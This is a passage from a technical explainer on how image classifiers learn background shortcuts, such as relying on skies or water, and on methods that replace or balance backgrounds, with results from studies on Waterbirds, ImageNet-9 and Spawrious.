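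The number of leftover images matters less than how unevenly the labels share a background. If a background appears ten times with one label and never with another, the ratio between the two labels is infinite, however large the rest of the collection is. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested this in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* with NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by context, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed one context from the training set, then put back a few of its images, all with the same label. In five of nine trials, ten such images among tens of thousands made the network give that label significantly more often to other objects in the same context.

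In the same work, networks learned an artificial pattern from even fewer examples. Researchers added a fixed patch of random noise to one to three images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or more images. The network then assigned that class a noticeably higher probability on new images with the same patch. These patterns were absent from every other class, so the results don't imply that a ratio of, say, 1.1 would have a comparable effect. They do show the risk of adding a new kind of background to only one class.

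### Variety without independence

Showing each class against many backgrounds does not remove the shortcut if each class has its own set of backgrounds. If ten skies appear only behind tanks and ten others appear only in empty scenes, each sky still identifies the label perfectly. Twenty skies may be harder to learn than one per label, but a network can still classify every training image correctly without using the tank.

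In their Waterbirds test without mismatched birds, Roder and Schweighofer also trained a network with heavy general-purpose augmentation, which blended pairs of images, pasted patches of one image into another and changed the colours. Worst-group accuracy was only 15.9%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The augmentation added plenty of variety, but none of the edits was designed to separate the bird from its usual surroundings. Blending and pasting may even have strengthened the link between bird and background, because they also mix the labels, so a patch of lake can count as partial evidence for "waterbird".

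Editing the right objects at random can also leave a correlation behind. Plumb and colleagues studied a tennis-racket detector that found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. They illustrate the problem with a set of 200 images in which a person appears in 90 of the 100 images with the main object and 10 of the 100 without it, making the person 9 times as common with the object. An earlier method randomly removes either the main object or the person from images and adds the edited copies to the set. The person then appears in 90 of 145 images with the main object (62%) and 55 of 165 without it (33%). This is still about 1.9 times as common, so the person remains a useful clue. Plumb and colleagues instead choose the edits so that the set has 90 images each with both the object and the person, only the object, only the person, and neither,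 which makes the person equally common with and without the object.

The same problem can remain within broad categories. Half of the photographs with each label might be cloudy, but with storm clouds above the tanks and thin white clouds above the empty scenes. The ratio for "cloudy" is then 1, but the ratio for "storm clouds" is not. Schrouff and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, among images with the same recorded kind of background, the remaining details of the background are unrelated to the label and the object. The object must also look the same, on average, with each kind of background. Drawing the background images for all labels from one shared pool satisfies the first requirement more directly than balancing a few categories.

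### What independence does not guarantee

A classifier may still fail on a kind of background that it has never seen. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this problem from a changed link between background and label. Suppose $p$ describes the training images, $q$ the test images and $z$ the background. For a finite number of backgrounds, their two measures are

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_{z\ \text{in both}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|$$

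$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\sum_{z\ \text{in only one}}\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|$$

Correlation shift measures how much the labels that go with familiar backgrounds have changed. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has backgrounds found only in training or only in testing. Both range from 0 to 1. Going from the original tank photographs to photographs with independent skies gives a correlation shift of 0.45 and a diversity shift of 0. Going from daytime photographs to a test set taken entirely at night gives a diversity shift of 1.

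Making the background independent of the label protects an ideal classifier when familiar skies are paired with different labels. It doesn't determine how a network responds to an unfamiliar background, such as a night sky, which might change the features the network extracts from the tank. Varied training backgrounds can make unfamiliar ones rarer, so variety is useful too. But general-purpose training methods had little success with this problem in 2021. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for unfamiliar data, using four datasets dominated by diversity shift, in which the test data have features absent from training. Ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy, and the best of the other methods averaged 71.1%.

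Independence also does not force a classifier to use the whole object. In the example with cows and penguins, Puli and colleagues note that counting legs would be enough, because the rest of the body adds no further information about the label. Recognizing a patch of hide or feathers might work equally well. Both rules use the foreground, but counting legs could fail when grass hides them, and relying on texture could fail when a new animal has a similar texture.

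Other shortcuts can also remain. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the top left or top right of their digit images, so that its position was related to both the label and the colour of the noise. They balanced only the colour. On images where neither the colour nor the cross was related to the label, accuracy was 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group, much lower than without the cross. Editing the images can also create a new shortcut. Plumb and colleagues point out that covering people with grey boxes only in photographs that contain a tennis racket makes every grey box indicate a racket.

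Some features combine the object with the background, which breaks the assumption that the two clues are separate. In another invented case, a simple classifier uses only the average brightness of a picture. A tank lowers the brightness by one unit and clouds lower it by two. The classifier labels a picture "tank" whenever it is darker than an empty scene under a clear sky. In training, the four combinations of scene and sky are equally common, so the sky alone has no relation to the label. The rule is wrong only for empty scenes under clouds, so its accuracy is 75%. If all tanks later appear under clouds and all empty scenes under clear skies, accuracy rises to 100%. If all tanks appear under clear skies and all empty scenes under clouds, it drops to 50%. The classifier therefore still depends on the sky, despite the varied backgrounds in training.

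A bear's fur colour is a more natural example, since it can depend on where the bear lives. Schrouff and colleagues imitated such a mixture by letting the label and the other factor jointly determine the colour of the noise in their digit images, and worst-group accuracy was 0% even after balancing. Pasting the same cut-out onto different backgrounds avoids some mixtures, but contrast, shadows and reflected light can still depend on both the object and the background. *When More is Less* (2023) studied medical images where the shortcut was the hospital that took the image. Giving two hospitals' data the same disease rate often improved worst-group performance, but in many cases training on a single hospital's data was still better.

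### How real networks differ from the ideal classifier

The ideal tank classifier used the sky because the sky was more reliable than the object cue. Real networks also favour features that are simple or cover many pixels, and training can lead them to use a less reliable feature instead of a perfectly reliable one.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, isolated this effect in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One input always matched the label. A second input, the shortcut, had values ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model learned to label every training example correctly, but on new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below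 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, standard training moves towards the smallest weights that put every training example a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Because the shortcut's values are large, a small weight on it is enough for most examples. The model then fits the exceptions using their random noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples. ResNet-50's results on the exceptions in Waterbirds are consistent with this.

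Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the shortcut's values are large enough, there are enough noisy inputs and fewer than 10% of training examples are exceptions. In the tank example, replacing about 11% of the skies pushes exceptions above 10%. Beyond that the proof no longer applies, but a real network might still use the sky. The 22% threshold for the ideal classifier is therefore a poor guide to how many backgrounds a real network needs. Puli and colleagues also propose changing the loss so that all training examples end up at a similar distance from the boundary. In the linear task, a model with exactly equal distances relies only on the perfect feature, provided there are more training examples than inputs.

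*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* directly measured how far networks depart from the ideal classifier. For artificial data with two known features, it calculated how much the ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut and subtracted this from the network's reliance, giving a bias score that can range from −1 to 1. One network scored 0.53, and deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had relatively little, although the experiment by Puli and colleagues shows that they aren't immune. The shortcut always predicted the label better than chance, so the study did not test a shortcut completely independent of the label.

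*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network for which the intended rule depends on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a simple linear feature. The paper proves that the shortcut eventually dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The training algorithm also affects which feature a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common algorithms, SGD and Adam, on data with a complex feature that always predicts the label and a simple one that predicts it less reliably. The network trained with Adam relied more on the complex feature and was more accurate on the test set.

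However, a strong correlation does not always produce a shortcut. Plumb and colleagues built training sets from 13 pairs of objects in everyday photographs and varied how often the two objects appeared together. For five of the pairs, accuracy on balanced images barely fell even when the correlation was almost perfect.

The digit experiment gives encouraging evidence for the case of complete independence. Schrouff and colleagues tried to recover the colour of the noise from the network's last internal layer. They succeeded 99.6% of the time when colour and label had gone together in training, but only 48.6% after balancing, no better than guessing. The result was less clear for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, but they could still recover gender from the network 70.9%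 of the time, down from 86.8%. They suspect that another attribute, which they had not balanced, was still related to hair colour.

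## How are the varied skies, snow, forests and lighting made?

Few photo collections show every class against the same range of backgrounds, so researchers usually have to make the missing pictures. They take new photographs, paste cut-out objects onto other scenes, edit or generate pictures with an image model, or render objects from 3D recordings. They also change the brightness and colours of existing photographs.

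| Route | What it varies | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | Scene, weather and light | The objects, and time | Conditions on the day differ by class |
| Cutting and pasting | Scene, object's size and position | Masks | Missing parts, old background, visible seams |
| Editing with an image model | Scene, weather, time of day | Text descriptions and a filter | The object changes too |
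| Generating whole pictures | Whatever a text can describe | Text descriptions | The object is missing or wrong |
| Rendering in 3D | Scene and viewpoint | A 3D model or video of each object | Blurred or deformed objects |
| Changing brightness and colour | Overall tone | Only the original images | Useful colours disappear, the scene remains |

### New photographs

New photographs have real shadows and weather and no seams between object and background, but they take the most work. Photographing nine kinds of object in six settings, with fifty photographs of each combination, requires 2,700 photographs. Roder and Schweighofer point out that some combinations of object and background are rare or physically difficult to arrange.

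New photographs can also introduce a shortcut, like the bubbles in Dietterich's insect project. Photographing a few specimens of every class in each session would have spread that session's bubbles over all the classes. The same precaution works for clouds, sunlight and camera settings.

Getting real images, where possible, may be worth the effort. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports a comparison on Waterbirds in which the editing method ALIA had higher overall accuracy than every alternative except adding real data.

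### Brightness, colour, weather and the direction of light

The simplest change multiplies every pixel of an image by a random number $a$, which makes the image darker or brighter. Suppose cloudy photographs have an average brightness of 90 and sunny ones 150. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the cloudy ones will then average between 45 and 135, and the sunny ones between 75 and 225. A picture between 75 and 135 could be either, but anything darker is cloudy and anything brighter is sunny. Random scaling therefore only weakens the brightness cue, while rescaling every picture to the same average brightness would remove it.

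However, the clouds themselves would remain visible. In the radar experiments with military vehicles, large networks still used the texture of the ground after the researchers evened out its brightness.

Colour changes can also remove evidence the classifier should use, since some birds differ mainly in plumage colour. Roder and Schweighofer included random colour changes in the heavy augmentation that did badly on Waterbirds. That augmentation also mixed images in two ways, so the result doesn't show the effect of the colour changes alone.

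Adding realistic fog to an image requires an estimate of each pixel's distance from the camera, because fog hides distant trees more than a nearby animal. Snow covers the ground, but it can also settle on the object being classified and hide part of it.

Changing the direction of light is harder still. Mirroring a photograph moves the sun from left to right, but any other direction requires new shading and shadows. A program can calculate these only from the object's shape and the way its surface reflects light, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record directly. *PeRFception* (Jeong, Shin et al., 2022) mentions a collection of 3D household objects that includes such surface data, but professional artists had to design it by hand.

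### Editing and generating scenes with diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. A technique called SDEdit edits a photograph by adding noise to it and having the model remove the noise according to a new description. Adding a little noise hardly changes the scene, while adding a lot changes the object as well.

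ALIA, which Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes the descriptions automatically. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes its steps. First, a model captions example images from the conditions in which the classifier will have to work. The language model GPT-4 then condenses the captions into a list of settings, such as a grassy field with trees or a forest in the dark, leaving out any mention of the classes. Finally, SDEdit or a similar tool edits the training photographs to match these settings.

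Some edits damage the object, so ALIA filters the results. According to *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024), ALIA trains a classifier on the original images and records its average confidence in the correct label for each class. ALIA discards an edited image if the classifier confidently gives it a different label, on the assumption that the edit has made the object look like another class. It also discards images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence, because they probably add little to the originals.

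This filter could discard the wrong images when the training data contain a background shortcut. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently label a waterbird in a forest "landbird", and the filter will then remove one of the images most needed for retraining. This evidently didn't prevent gains on Waterbirds, where the survey reports a 7% improvement in class-balanced accuracy for ALIA over other augmentation methods.

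ALIA also never checks whether its descriptions produce images that help the classifier. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* proposes a method that revises the descriptions using feedback from the classifier and reports better results with fewer images.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) keeps the misleading background and generates a new object. Its method, SCGS, trains a classifier in the ordinary way and collects the training images it misclassifies. If the classifier has labelled a dog on a bed "cat", an attribution map for "cat" should highlight the bed. SCGS keeps the highlighted region and uses a diffusion model to generate the rest of the picture from the true label, "dog", which adds more dogs on beds to the training set. SCGS groups the errors in each class by similarity and samples a fifth of them,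 to cover different kinds of misleading background without generating too many images.

On Waterbirds, SCGS raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 77.9%. When the diffusion model redrew the sampled images without a mask, this accuracy was 73.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on the attribution map. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little effect on large datasets.

SCGS also depends on training errors. The fully trained ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues labelled every Waterbirds training image correctly, so SCGS would have had nothing to edit. If the map highlights part of the dog along with the bed, the new picture may contain pieces of two dogs.

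A text-to-image model can also generate the whole picture. Spawrious, a dataset for testing background shortcuts, uses generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, including desert, jungle and snow. Each picture's label comes from its text description, so the label is wrong if the model draws the wrong breed or no dog at all. Roder and Schweighofer ran the segmentation model SAM 3 on these images, and it failed to find a dog in fewer than 0.1% of them. In most of those failures, the dog was tiny and hard to recognise. This check would not have caught a dog that looked like the wrong breed.

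An image model may also draw the same object differently in different settings, for instance by always showing off-road vehicles from the front. To prevent this, Roder and Schweighofer asked for consistent framing and viewpoints in every description when they generated 4,096 pictures of four vehicle types in four settings.

AGA, a method described in *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), generates a background from text and pastes a real object onto it, so the object stays intact. Nauen and colleagues prefer to reuse the backgrounds of real photographs, because generated backgrounds may reflect the image model's biases.

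### Cutting and pasting, step by step

AutoBackSwap, which Roder and Schweighofer published in June 2026, automates background replacement. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. A person divides 287 of the 4,795 training images into 16 by 16 patches and marks every patch that contains part of the bird. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these examples to estimate the probability that a patch belongs to a bird. It then does this for the whole training set.
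3. The program converts these probabilities into two masks for each image, one to cut out the bird and one to remove it from the background.
4. AOT-GAN, a network that fills in missing parts of images, paints over the hole.
5. The program picks a bird and then randomly draws one of the filled backgrounds for it.
6. It resizes, shifts and rotates the bird and pastes it onto the background.
7. The classifier trains on the new picture in the ordinary way, with the bird's original label. The program keeps making new combinations throughout training.

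AutoBackSwap uses separate masks for the bird cut-out and the background. The cut-out should contain as little of the old scene as possible, or the label will still appear with its usual background. The background should contain no part of the bird, because AOT-GAN could paint another bird around a leftover wing. If the cut-out included patches with a bird probability above, say, 70%, and the background included those below 30%, a patch at 50% would go into neither. Roder and Schweighofer chose the actual thresholds by inspecting sample images, but an automatic choice worked almost as well.

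To study labelling errors, they replaced the hand-made labels with labels calculated from the exact outlines of the birds. The standard labels counted a patch as bird if at least a quarter of its pixels showed the bird, the generous labels required only one pixel, and the strict labels required every pixel. The generous labels reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly, while the strict ones reduced it sharply.

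A likely reason is that strict labels remove the bird's edges from the cut-out, including thin parts such as the beak and legs, and may leave them in the background. Generous labels add a fringe of the old scene to the cut-out, but the rest of the background is still random. It is therefore safer to include doubtful patches when labelling by hand.

Worst-group accuracy dropped substantially when the patches were too large, as with grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4, however many images had labels. Grids finer than 16 by 16 gave modest gains if there were enough labelled images. In the vehicle pictures, replacing the detector's masks with more exact ones raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%.

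The quality of the filling mattered less. AOT-GAN was only about 2 points better in the worst group than filling the hole with scrambled pixels, scrambled patches or the image's average colour. Plain grey and random noise did worst. Crude filling can leave a visible silhouette of the old bird, but because backgrounds are drawn at random, a duck's silhouette is as likely to appear behind a landbird as behind another duck. The silhouette therefore doesn't help predict the label, which is probably why it does little harm.

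Roder and Schweighofer also compared three rules for drawing the background.

| Rule | Worst-group accuracy, full training set | Worst-group accuracy, no mismatched birds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose water or land at random, then a background of that kind | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Choose a label at random, then a background from its images | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Choose any background at random | 93.1% | 91.7% |

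These differences are about the same size as the variation between training runs, so they don't establish which rule is best. All three rules draw the background without regard to the label of the bird placed on it, so background and label are independent. The rules differ in how often each kind of scene appears. Only 26% of the images in the full training set show water, so drawing from all backgrounds gives mostly land. Choosing a label first gives water about half the time, because 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images show it. AutoBackSwap normally uses this rule because it doesn't require recording which images show water.

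The method doesn't check whether the resulting picture is plausible. A duck may hang in the air, and rotating the cut-out also rotates the shading on it. Roder and Schweighofer found no loss of average accuracy from these unrealistic pictures in their tests, but they warn that such pictures could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses.

### Finding the object automatically

General segmentation models can replace the hand-labelled patches when they recognise the object. For ImageNet, Nauen and colleagues prompted one with the class and a broader category, such as "sorrel, a type of horse", because it might not know the rarer word. By repeating this with broader categories, they obtained up to three candidate masks per image. They used each candidate to cut out the object and filled the hole it left. Six trained classifiers then labelled both parts, which gave each candidate a score:

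$$\log \bar p_{\text{fg}}+\log\left(1-\bar p_{\text{bg}}\right)+2\log\left(1-\left|\frac{\text{size of object}}{\text{size of background}}-0.1\right|\right)$$

Here $\bar p_{\text{fg}}$ is the classifiers' average probability for the correct class given only the object, and $\bar p_{\text{bg}}$ is the same average given only the background. The last term mainly discourages masks that cover too much of the picture.

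Suppose a tight mask leaves a horse's legs in the background, so the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.40. The first two terms give log(0.90 × 0.60) = log 0.54. A looser mask with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05 gives log(0.80 × 0.95) = log 0.76, so it scores higher if the sizes are similar.

If the classifiers themselves use backgrounds, an empty meadow may count as evidence for "sorrel", and the score then wrongly favours masks that remove some of the meadow along with the horse. The size term limits this. Nauen and colleagues also discarded the tenth of backgrounds that were at least 80% filled in.

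A mask can also be made from the classifier's own attribution map. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way and compute a map for each image. They hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and measure the network's error each time. The error stays low while the hidden pixels are unimportant and rises steeply once the part the network relied on is hidden. Their program sets the mask's boundary where the steep rise begins.

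This mask marks whatever the network used, which could be the bird or the lake. The method combines the marked part of one image with the unmarked part of an image from another class, and gives the new image the first image's label. If the marked part is a lake, the new image may show a landbird on water with the label "waterbird", which strengthens the shortcut.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore trained one version that treated the marked parts as objects and another that treated them as backgrounds. They kept the version with the better worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so they needed group labels for those images. Treating the marked part as the object worked better on Waterbirds and two other datasets. Treating it as the background worked better on images that joined a digit to a photograph, where the network had mostly used the digit.

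Even on Waterbirds, the map misses the bird in some images. This happens more often when the network's error on the image is high, so the method combines only images with low error.

### How the editing can create a new cue

Cut-out objects often have sharp edges, and the light on them may not match the new scene. Nauen and colleagues blur the edge of the mask slightly before pasting. The remaining traces of pasting do little harm if they are equally common in every class, but if only the tank images have them, the classifier can learn to detect those traces instead of the tanks.

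To avoid this, Plumb and colleagues' SPIRE method balances the objects and also makes traces of editing equally common with both labels where possible. The table shows two versions of their 200-image example, one where rackets and people usually appear together and one where they rarely do. Balancing either set takes 160 edited copies.

| Edited copies | Racket and person usually together | Racket and person rarely together |
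|---|---|---|
| An object added | 80, of which 40 show a racket | 80, all of which show a racket |
| An object removed | 80, of which 40 show a racket | 80, none of which show a racket |

SPIRE edits training images so that the presence of a person is no longer a useful clue to whether an image contains a racket. When rackets and people usually appear together in the original images, the edits reveal nothing about the label. When they rarely do, the set lacks images with both objects and images with neither. SPIRE adds an object to make the first kind and removes one to make the second, so a classifier can use traces of an added object as a clue that the image contains a racket.

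When rackets are rare, full balancing would require a very large number of edited images. SPIRE then adds only enough to make the two objects independent. Let $B$ be the number of images with both objects, $M$ with only the racket, $S$ with only the person, and $N$ with neither. If rackets are more common in images with people, SPIRE adds $\delta$ copies with the person removed and $\delta$ with the racket removed. The condition that Plumb and colleagues give for $\delta$ simplifies to

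$$(M+\delta)(S+\delta)=B\,N$$

For an invented collection with $B=200$, $M=100$, $S=700$ and $N=800$, the solution is $\delta=100$. Before the edits, 22% of the images with a person and 11% of those without show a racket. After the edits, 20% of each group do. Half of the edited copies show a racket, so traces of removal don't indicate whether a racket is present either.

Some edits can't change an image's label. Removing a few objects doesn't turn a runway into a street, for example. In these cases, SPIRE removes the companion object from every image that has it and adds it to every image that doesn't. If most runway pictures contained an aeroplane, most would now have an edited copy with a grey box where the aeroplane was, and the box would predict "runway" as well as the aeroplane did. Replacing backgrounds doesn't change the label either, but it avoids this problem if every class goes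 through the same procedure at the same rate.

### How often to replace the background

Jeong and colleagues tested different rates of replacement using 3D recordings. They converted about 18,600 videos of everyday objects into models that store the colour and density of small cells of space. A program can render such a model from new camera positions if they are close to the original ones. Because the object and the background are stored separately, the program can also show the object in front of another video's background, but the object keeps its original lighting.

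They trained networks on rendered images, with a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of replacing each background, and tested the networks on the original video images. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Backgrounds replaced | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| 100% | 83.6% | 87.1% |

Replacing half of the backgrounds helped a little, but replacing all of them didn't. Rendering itself also lowered the networks' scores, since the same networks reached 86.8% and 89.5% when trained on the original images.

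The right share of backgrounds to replace depends on whether the classifier will be used on images where objects appear against their usual backgrounds. The test images in these results showed objects in their natural surroundings, where a fitting background can help, so the results don't show that 50% is the best rate for removing a shortcut. In the worked example with tanks, the sky kept a third of its original weight after half of the skies were changed. AutoBackSwap replaces every background, and it did well on birds in the wrong surroundings.

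Many methods mix edited images with originals, partly to protect accuracy on natural photographs. In ForAug, the share of originals can stay constant or rise during training. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues add the average error on combined images, multiplied by a weight, to the average error on the originals. A weight of 1 was enough to raise worst-group accuracy considerably.

Keeping the original images also carries a risk, because they retain the old link between background and label and lack the seams of the edited images. A network could in principle learn to ignore the background when it detects seams and use it otherwise. It would then do well on edited test images and fail on real photographs. Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy only on natural images, so a network can't benefit from traces of editing. Pasting some objects back onto their own filled backgrounds, which ForAug can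 also do, makes seams a less reliable sign that the background has changed.

### Retraining the whole network or only the last layer

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the earlier layers already represent both the bird and the lake, changing only those weights may be enough to remove the background shortcut. For ResNet-50 with two classes, that means adjusting about 4,000 numbers instead of more than 20 million.

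Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then retrains the last layer on data in which all groups have equal weight. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%. When the training data contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the last layer had no examples from which to learn that a lake background was unreliable, and DFR reached only 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training.

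Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also retrain only the last layer, but they create the exceptions by combining images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to 92.3%, which suggests that the original network already had most of the features it needed to recognise the birds. On the images that joined a digit to a photograph, it rose from 72.8% to 89.2%, although the original network had relied mainly on the digit.

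Retraining only the last layer can't supply a feature that the earlier layers never learned, so retraining the whole network is safer when the original training data had few or no exceptions to the background shortcut. AutoBackSwap retrains the whole network and reached 93.0% on the full Waterbirds training set, about the same as the method of Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues. The two methods also differ in their masks and in how they used group labels to choose settings, so we can't tell from the similar scores whether retraining the earlier layers helps.

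## How well does the retraining work, and what does it cost?

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the Mixed-Rand version of ImageNet-9, which places each object on a background from a random class. They also trained it on the other versions, with the same number of images each time, and on the enlarged set of ordinary photographs. The table shows the accuracy of six of these networks on new images, where guessing would give 11%.

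| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |
| Only-FG (objects on black) | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% | 22.6% |
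| Original, enlarged about four times | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 43.6% |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or about 18 according to its full results. On Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from the next class in the list, accuracy rose by 22.3 points. The background gap fell from 20.2 points to about zero.

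Retraining lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of the drop seems to come from pasting objects onto new backgrounds, because the network trained on Mixed-Same lost 10.9 points even though its backgrounds still matched the labels. The researchers removed badly cut objects by hand only from the test set, so some training images probably had objects with missing parts or leftover scenery. Better masks might avoid much of this loss.

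Two other ways of changing the backgrounds worked badly. The network trained on objects against black never had to separate an object from a scene, and it labelled only 35.9% of the Mixed-Rand images correctly. The network trained on Mixed-Next did well on images of that kind but labelled only 48.5% correctly when the background fitted the object. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that each background indicates the previous class in the list. Plumb and colleagues warned of this risk when edits do more than make the background independent of the class.

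Training on more ordinary photographs also helped. The network trained on the enlarged set was at least as accurate as the Mixed-Rand network on every version that shows the object, but it still had a background gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues report no network trained on the enlarged set with random backgrounds, so we don't know how much combining the two would help.

Saliency maps, a type of attribution map, highlighted more of the object for the network trained on Mixed-Rand than for the one trained on Original, but the comparison was a figure of two images, without measurements.

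### Birds with no exceptions in training

The 2026 tests of AutoBackSwap are more demanding, because some of the training sets contain no birds on mismatched backgrounds at all. Roder and Schweighofer compared it with DFR, which retrains only the last layer, and with several others:

- Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error.
- CORAL encourages the network to compute similar features for images with different backgrounds.
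- AFR also retrains only the last layer, but gives more weight to images on which the first network did badly.
- A 2021 method by Chang and colleagues replaces backgrounds using exact masks, and also trains the network to be less confident in the label when the object is missing.

These are the Waterbirds results for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Worst group, full training set | Overall, full training set | Worst group, no mismatched birds | Overall, no mismatched birds |
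|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Heavy general augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 93.6% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

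When the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, DFR, AFR, Group DRO and CORAL all did worse than ordinary training, because they need examples that break the link between bird and background. Background replacement creates these examples, so AutoBackSwap lost less than a point of worst-group accuracy and beat the method of Chang and colleagues by 13.1 points. It also needed only 287 roughly labelled images, while Chang's method needs an exact mask for every training image.

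Without mismatched birds, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8% in the worst group with a vision transformer, a different type of network, against 45.5% for the method of Chang and colleagues. That lead may be exaggerated, because Roder and Schweighofer used a general recipe to transfer the settings instead of retuning each method.

AutoBackSwap also relies on some group information, though not during training. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and did the same for the other methods. When they removed the mismatched birds from the Waterbirds training set, they reused the settings chosen for the full set. Someone whose collection contains no exceptions would have to choose these settings without worst-group accuracy as a guide.

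The overall figures also don't measure how AutoBackSwap affects accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings. In the Waterbirds test set, half of the birds of each kind are on the wrong background, which favors a classifier that ignores the background. A test set with the same proportions as the training set would measure this effect better. The finished classifier is no slower, since the detector and the inpainting network run before training.

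*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports similar results with PEEL, which trains on edited images and penalises the network if an edit changes its prediction. With exact background swaps, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1% to 94.0%. When a text-guided image editor made the changes instead, it reached only 80.0%. The editor rarely damaged the object, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the editor makes the intended change.

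### Dogs and vehicles

Spawrious, the dataset of generated dog pictures, has two kinds of test. In the one-to-one tests, nine in ten training pictures of each breed show that breed's own setting, and the rest show a setting shared by all breeds. The test images show the breeds in different settings. In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share one pair of settings during training and the other two share another pair. The two groups of breeds swap settings in the test images.

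The table shows worst-group accuracy. CLIP, Qwen3-VL and SAM 3 had no training on these pictures.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP | Qwen3-VL | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 72.8% | 59.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 73.4% | 59.9% |
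| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 85.7% | 59.7% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 51.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 64.0% |

Among the trained methods, AutoBackSwap came first in four of the six tests. In the easy one-to-one test, it did no better than ordinary training and scored 4.4 points below Chang and colleagues' method. It also trailed that method in the hard many-to-many test, though its results varied a lot between runs. Its lead in the medium many-to-many test was only 0.2 points. The two methods perform similarly on these pictures, which is a good result for AutoBackSwap given its coarser masks. However, to save time, Roder and Schweighofer derived its 400 labelled examples from SAM 3's outlines instead of marking them by hand.

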